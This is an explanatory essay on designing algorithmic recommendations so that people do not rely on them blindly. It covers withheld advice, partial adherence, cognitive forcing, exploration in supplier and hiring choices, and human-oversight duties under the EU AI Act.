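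Second, the system should sometimes make no recommendation. In the earlier example, a buyer would accept up to a 25 per cent chance of a late delivery from B, but fear of a reprimand lowered that limit to 12.5 per cent. Suppose a buyer has visited B's plant and puts the chance at 15 per cent. The buyer will order from A if the screen recommends it, but from B if the screen makes no recommendation, because there is then nothing to go against. Ordering from B gains the company €40 on average, because it has an 85 per cent chance of saving €100 and a 15 per cent chance of losing €300.

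The best time for a system to withhold a recommendation is when it barely favours one option over another, because the recommendation is then worth least. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a designer who can withhold recommendations can always find a rule that does at least as well as the person alone and the algorithm alone. The proof assumes that nobody is penalised for a mistake made when the system gave no recommendation. A manager who criticised staff for taking a risk in those cases would undo the benefit.

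The same reasoning applies to risk scores. A buyer may read a 26 per cent chance of late delivery as advice to avoid supplier B. Hiding middling scores removes information, so buyers who are not afraid to go against a score would do worse, though those who are afraid may do better.

This is theory, but McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested related designs in an online hiring game (*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*). Each of 1,083 people made 25 decisions about imaginary applicants. The person knew which job the applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76 per cent of decisions right.

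| Algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive: recommends the best decision across all applicants of that type | 76.2% |
| Predictive, but silent about two of the five types | 78.8% |
| Complementary: ignores engineers when working out its advice | 81.6% |
| Complementary, but silent about two of the five types | 80.1% |

The predictive and complementary algorithms gave different advice about only one personality type, E. The predictive algorithm recommended hiring these applicants because enough of them were good when engineers were included. The complementary algorithm left out the engineers, whom people could recognise as good without help, and recommended against hiring. Always following its advice could not have produced better decisions than always following the predictive algorithm's. But people overrode it more often, mostly when they were right to, and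 made better decisions.

Silence improved results with the predictive algorithm but not with the complementary one, where they fell slightly, possibly by chance. Advice designed around what the person did not know helped most. But the designers knew exactly what information each side had, which is unusual. A company would first have to find out where its buyers go wrong without advice, for instance by running a silent trial. The experiment also did not test whether silence relieves the fear of blame, because nobody in the game feared a reprimand.

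### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Recommendations can also fail because each one relies on people following the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study such sequences. They assume that a person follows each recommendation with probability *θ* and otherwise does what they have always done:

actual behaviour = *θ* × recommended behaviour + (1 − *θ*) × usual behaviour

One of their examples can be put in purchasing terms. The system recommends moving to supplier B, which saves €100. It then recommends booking B's deliveries a week ahead, which the team has never had to do with A. A buyer who moves to B but books in the usual way causes a breakdown that costs €2,000. The expected result of recommending the move is:

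*θ* × [€100 − (1 − *θ*) × €2,000]

| Chance of following each recommendation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 100% | €100 gain |
| 95% | €0 |
| 90% | €90 loss |
| 50% | €450 loss |

If buyers follow less than 95 per cent of the advice, the company does better to keep recommending A, even though B would be better if they followed all of it. A designer who assumed full compliance would recommend B and leave the company worse off than if it had never installed the system.

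The adherence-aware method avoids this by averaging, for every possible recommendation, what happens if the person follows it and what happens if they do as usual, weighted by *θ*. It then looks for the best plan in the ordinary way. If the company has estimated *θ* and its usual practice correctly, the method's advice cannot do worse than that practice. In a simulation of machine repairs where the usual practice was never to repair, ignoring partial adherence lost up to 13 per cent of the achievable return. When the usual practice was more sensible, the loss was at most 4 per cent.

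The method changes nothing when decisions are independent, as many of the team's orders are. If a person ignores advice at random, the designer has no reason to change it, because the best advice for that order is still to recommend the best decision. McLaughlin and Spiess reach a different conclusion about single decisions because the people in their model have reasons for departing from advice, including things they know.

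A company that wants more variety should be cautious about this method, because when people follow little of the advice, the best plan is to recommend what they already do. That may be right for the next order, but it would strengthen the existing pattern.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a warehouse test at the online retailer Alibaba, in which Sun and colleagues identified orders for which packers would probably reject the recommended box size. Changing the recommendations for those orders reduced departures from the system's recommendations by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent.

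### Deciding before the recommendation appears

None of these designs helps a buyer who accepts A without thinking. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions: having people decide before seeing the recommendation, making them wait for it, and making them ask to see it. Together, the three versions reduced over-reliance compared with designs that immediately showed the recommendation and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others.

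Agudo and colleagues later ran two experiments, published in 2024, in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. This supports asking people for their own decision before showing them a recommendation, but neither set of experiments followed people through months of similar work.

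In the purchasing team, the buyer would open at least two profiles and name a supplier before the ranking appears. If that takes five minutes, it would take about 17 hours a year for all 200 orders, or a little over three hours for a random fifth of them. Doing it for a fifth would give buyers some practice at choosing unaided, but it would do little for the other 160 orders unless the practice changed how buyers used the ranking.

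People who must enter their own choice before seeing the recommendation can still answer out of habit. A buyer who has seen A ranked first 150 times may type "A" as automatically as they once clicked on it. People may also stick to a choice once they have recorded it, and so reject advice that would have helped them.

### An AI system that sometimes says nothing

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 that shows how often people can reject good advice after deciding for themselves. The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions with two good options and two or three poor ones. People chose an option, read the AI system's advice and could then change their choice. They were not told whether their choices were right.

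One group received advice on all eight decisions. The researchers told the other group that the system advised selectively, and on two of the middle four decisions the system displayed only "No advice available". The researchers picked those two at random, so the lack of advice did not indicate how difficult a decision was. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice, which always recommended a good option that the person had not chosen.

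The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 who rated their financial skills highest, silence raised acceptance of the final advice from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, although the fall in the second group could have been chance. How well people actually chose before seeing advice did not predict how they would respond to silence.

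Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from tiring of it. Wolczynski and colleagues compared a group that sometimes got no advice with a group that always got it, looking at cases where these experts' first answer was poor. Before advice was first withheld, the two groups accepted it at similar rates, 61 and 57 per cent. Afterwards, the rate was 67 per cent in the group that had experienced the withholding and 41 per cent in the group that always got advice. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and the fall in the second group was only marginally significant.

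Experts who had experienced silence also reported about a fifth less mental effort, while non-experts reported no change. Wolczynski and colleagues think this reduced effort explains the effect, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The comparison is also complicated because when one group got silence, the other got advice to switch to a different good option, even if the person had already chosen well. That could have annoyed people, though the researchers found no sign that those who met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

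The experiment tested whether people accept sound advice, but the purchasing team may have the opposite problem of accepting advice too readily. If buyers already accept 90 per cent of recommendations, withholding them on some orders could make buyers trust the ranking even more on the rest. McLaughlin and Spiess expect withholding a recommendation to help on the orders without one, because the buyer has to decide. Wolczynski and colleagues measured the effect on later orders, when recommendations resume. A company would need to check both effects. It might also let buyers who want advice on every order ask for it, since withholding recommendations had no measurable benefit for less confident people.

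### Reserving orders for exploration

Closer attention from buyers won't correct the ranking if there is no recent evidence about other suppliers. To get that evidence, the company has to explore, which means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is.

The simplest method is to reserve a fixed share of orders for suppliers other than the one ranked first. A company that places 200 orders a year and reserves five per cent would have ten trial orders. If these cost €40 more on average, including the cost of late deliveries, the trials would add €400 a year, or €2 for each of the 200 orders. If they uncover a supplier that saves €15 an order, the company would save €3,000 over the next 200 orders, or €2,500 after the €500 cost of switching. The expected saving over that year would cover the cost of the trials if the chance of finding such a supplier is at least 16 per cent.

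Giving ten exploratory orders to one supplier can correct an unlucky first impression. In the earlier example, the system abandoned supplier B after a single bad delivery and estimated its success rate at 33 per cent, although the true rate was 80 per cent. If B received all ten orders, about eight would go well and the estimate would rise to 69 per cent, just below A's 70. On average, B's estimate would overtake A's after the twelfth order. If ten suppliers received one order each, the company could compare their prices but would learn almost nothing about their punctuality. Asking for quotations would be a cheaper way to compare prices alone.

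If a company reserves a fixed share of orders for trials, it keeps testing suppliers it already knows are poor. It can instead give uncertain options a bonus. A common method, the upper confidence bound, ranks each supplier by the top of the plausible range for its true success rate. If A has delivered well on 126 of 180 orders, its rate is 70 per cent and the top of its range is roughly 77 per cent. If B has delivered well on six of ten, its rate is 60 per cent but the top of its range is about 90 per cent, so the system tries B. If B is still at 60 per cent after 100 orders, the top of its range will have dropped to about 70 per cent and the system will return to A.

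Both methods depend on buyers accepting the trial. A buyer who sees an unfamiliar name at the top may conclude that the ranking has stopped working, or may override it, in which case the company learns nothing. The screen should therefore label exploratory orders. The buyer also risks a late delivery, while later buyers benefit from the information, so a company should not count a failed trial against whoever placed the order.

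### A hiring algorithm that explores

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two algorithms for choosing which job applicants to invite to a first interview. It used applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. One algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. Both updated their predictions as interview results came in.

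| Who chose the interviewees | Share eventually hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than picking the applicants with the highest predictions, but 17 more than the recruiters. It also selected many more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, although nobody had given it that goal. The company had interviewed fewer people from these groups, so the algorithm was less certain about them and added a larger bonus to their scores. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. Li and colleagues also simulated changes in how promising applicants were, and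 exploring algorithms learned about these changes more effectively.

The company never used either algorithm. Li and colleagues worked from past records, which contain no outcomes for people whom recruiters had turned down, so they estimated these from similar applicants who had been interviewed. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed promising qualities that the data left out. To check, the researchers compared stricter recruiters with more lenient ones, since the company assigned applications to recruiters at random. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the stricter ones should have picked better applicants, but the people they picked did no better.

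The algorithms could also learn only from people the company had interviewed, so the study could not show everything that free exploration would have uncovered. Being hired does not mean someone will do the job well, and only a small group of hires had performance ratings. Those ratings showed no evidence that the algorithms picked worse workers, but the group is too selective to settle the question.

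### When exploration is unfair or unsafe

An interview is a mild form of exploration, because an applicant who is then turned down loses only an afternoon. However, interviewing an uncertain applicant takes a place from someone else. The case for exploring is weaker when it puts a person at serious risk and that person gains nothing from the information. A court should not jail people to improve its data if it would otherwise release them, and a hospital should not try an apparently worse treatment outside a properly approved trial to which the patient has agreed.

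Exploration is also unsafe when one failure would do irreversible damage. The purchasing team might exclude urgent orders and packaging that touches food from its trials, and try only suppliers that have passed the usual safety checks. A small firm may buy materials or turn down other work to win a first order, so in fairness the company should tell it if it has no intention of placing a second one, whatever the result.

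### Keeping a group from settling too early

A company with several buyers can learn more from exploration by giving each of them a different supplier to try. The ten reserved orders could go to ten suppliers, one per buyer. In the earlier example, this made the team about three times as likely to find a supplier better than A as when everyone tried the same one. Some buyers will get a weaker suggestion than they otherwise would, so the company should spread suggestions widely only when the scores are close or the information is valuable. If the buyers do not share their results, the company pays for ten trials but learns little from them.

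Choosing independently before sharing can correct buyers' mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues prefer. Before a team meeting, each buyer sends a shortlist and a reason to one colleague, who reveals them all together. Buyers who wrongly believe that everyone else wants A will find out. For ten buyers at half an hour each, this takes five hours in total. It can fail because buyers who work separately may still all have spent the year looking at the same ranking. Asking for the lists before the system is introduced, or asking a buyer who does not use it, would better test whether buyers agree for independent reasons.

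An organisation can review its buying pattern on a fixed date each year, so that the pattern lapses unless someone approves it, as a fixed-term contract would. Each December, a manager adds up the orders and writes the result as a proposal, such as "Supplier A for 90 per cent of next year's orders, worth about €900,000". Someone with authority to sign a contract of that size accepts or rejects the proposal after seeing offers from at least two other suppliers. If nobody accepts it by the end of January, the software stops placing A first and shows the leading suppliers in random order.

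A review can show that leaving supplier A would be expensive, but it does not make leaving cheaper. If the warehouse can handle only A's deliveries, the reviewer may have no real choice. Regular exploratory orders from supplier B can also help here, because they keep staff in practice with its forms and pallets.

Varied suggestions, separate shortlists and dated reviews follow from the mechanisms described by Heydari and by Sydow and colleagues. No field trial appears to have tested any of these measures, or protected overrides, as a remedy for repeated algorithmic recommendations.

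### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will make some organisations address the problem. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

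These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the regulation's changes in the text. The new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

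The European Union's amendments do not change the wording of Article 14, but they allow the Commission to limit some requirements, including those on oversight, for certain products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

A supplier ranking is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not cover the purchasing team. The Act's rule on AI literacy would apply if the team worked in the EU. Under the amended rule, an organisation that uses AI must take measures to help its staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

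Article 14 requires that people be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no target for how many wrong recommendations they must catch. When Vicente and Matute warned people about AI errors, the warning helped only partly. An organisation could train its staff and provide an override button, and hardly anyone might use it when a recommendation is wrong.

### When the review becomes a routine

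Any of these procedures can become another default that people accept without scrutiny. A manager who gets a proposal to renew A each December may sign it as readily as the buyers clicked on A. At Cigna, doctors formally reviewed each rejected claim but spent only 1.2 seconds on it.

A yearly review may be too rare to become a habit as frequent approvals can, but rarity alone does not make people examine what they approve. Although people in Anthropic's test of permission requests were least careful after 50 or more requests, they approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start. A reviewer may fail to examine a proposal because they are busy, do not want to embarrass a colleague, or have no other information.

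A review works better when it requires more than a signature. The company could remove the supplier names from three current offers and ask the reviewer to choose one before learning which is A's. It could also have someone from another department do the review every second year. Both measures take time, so the company should hold reviews only as often as the chance of finding a better supplier justifies. Monthly reviews in a stable market would waste money and lead managers to expect that reviews never find anything.

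A careful reviewer may renew supplier A's contract five years in a row because A is the best supplier. The minutes would look the same if the reviewer had paid no attention. The company could tell the difference by occasionally giving the reviewer a test file in which A charges €15 too much per order and checking, before any order goes out, whether the reviewer noticed.
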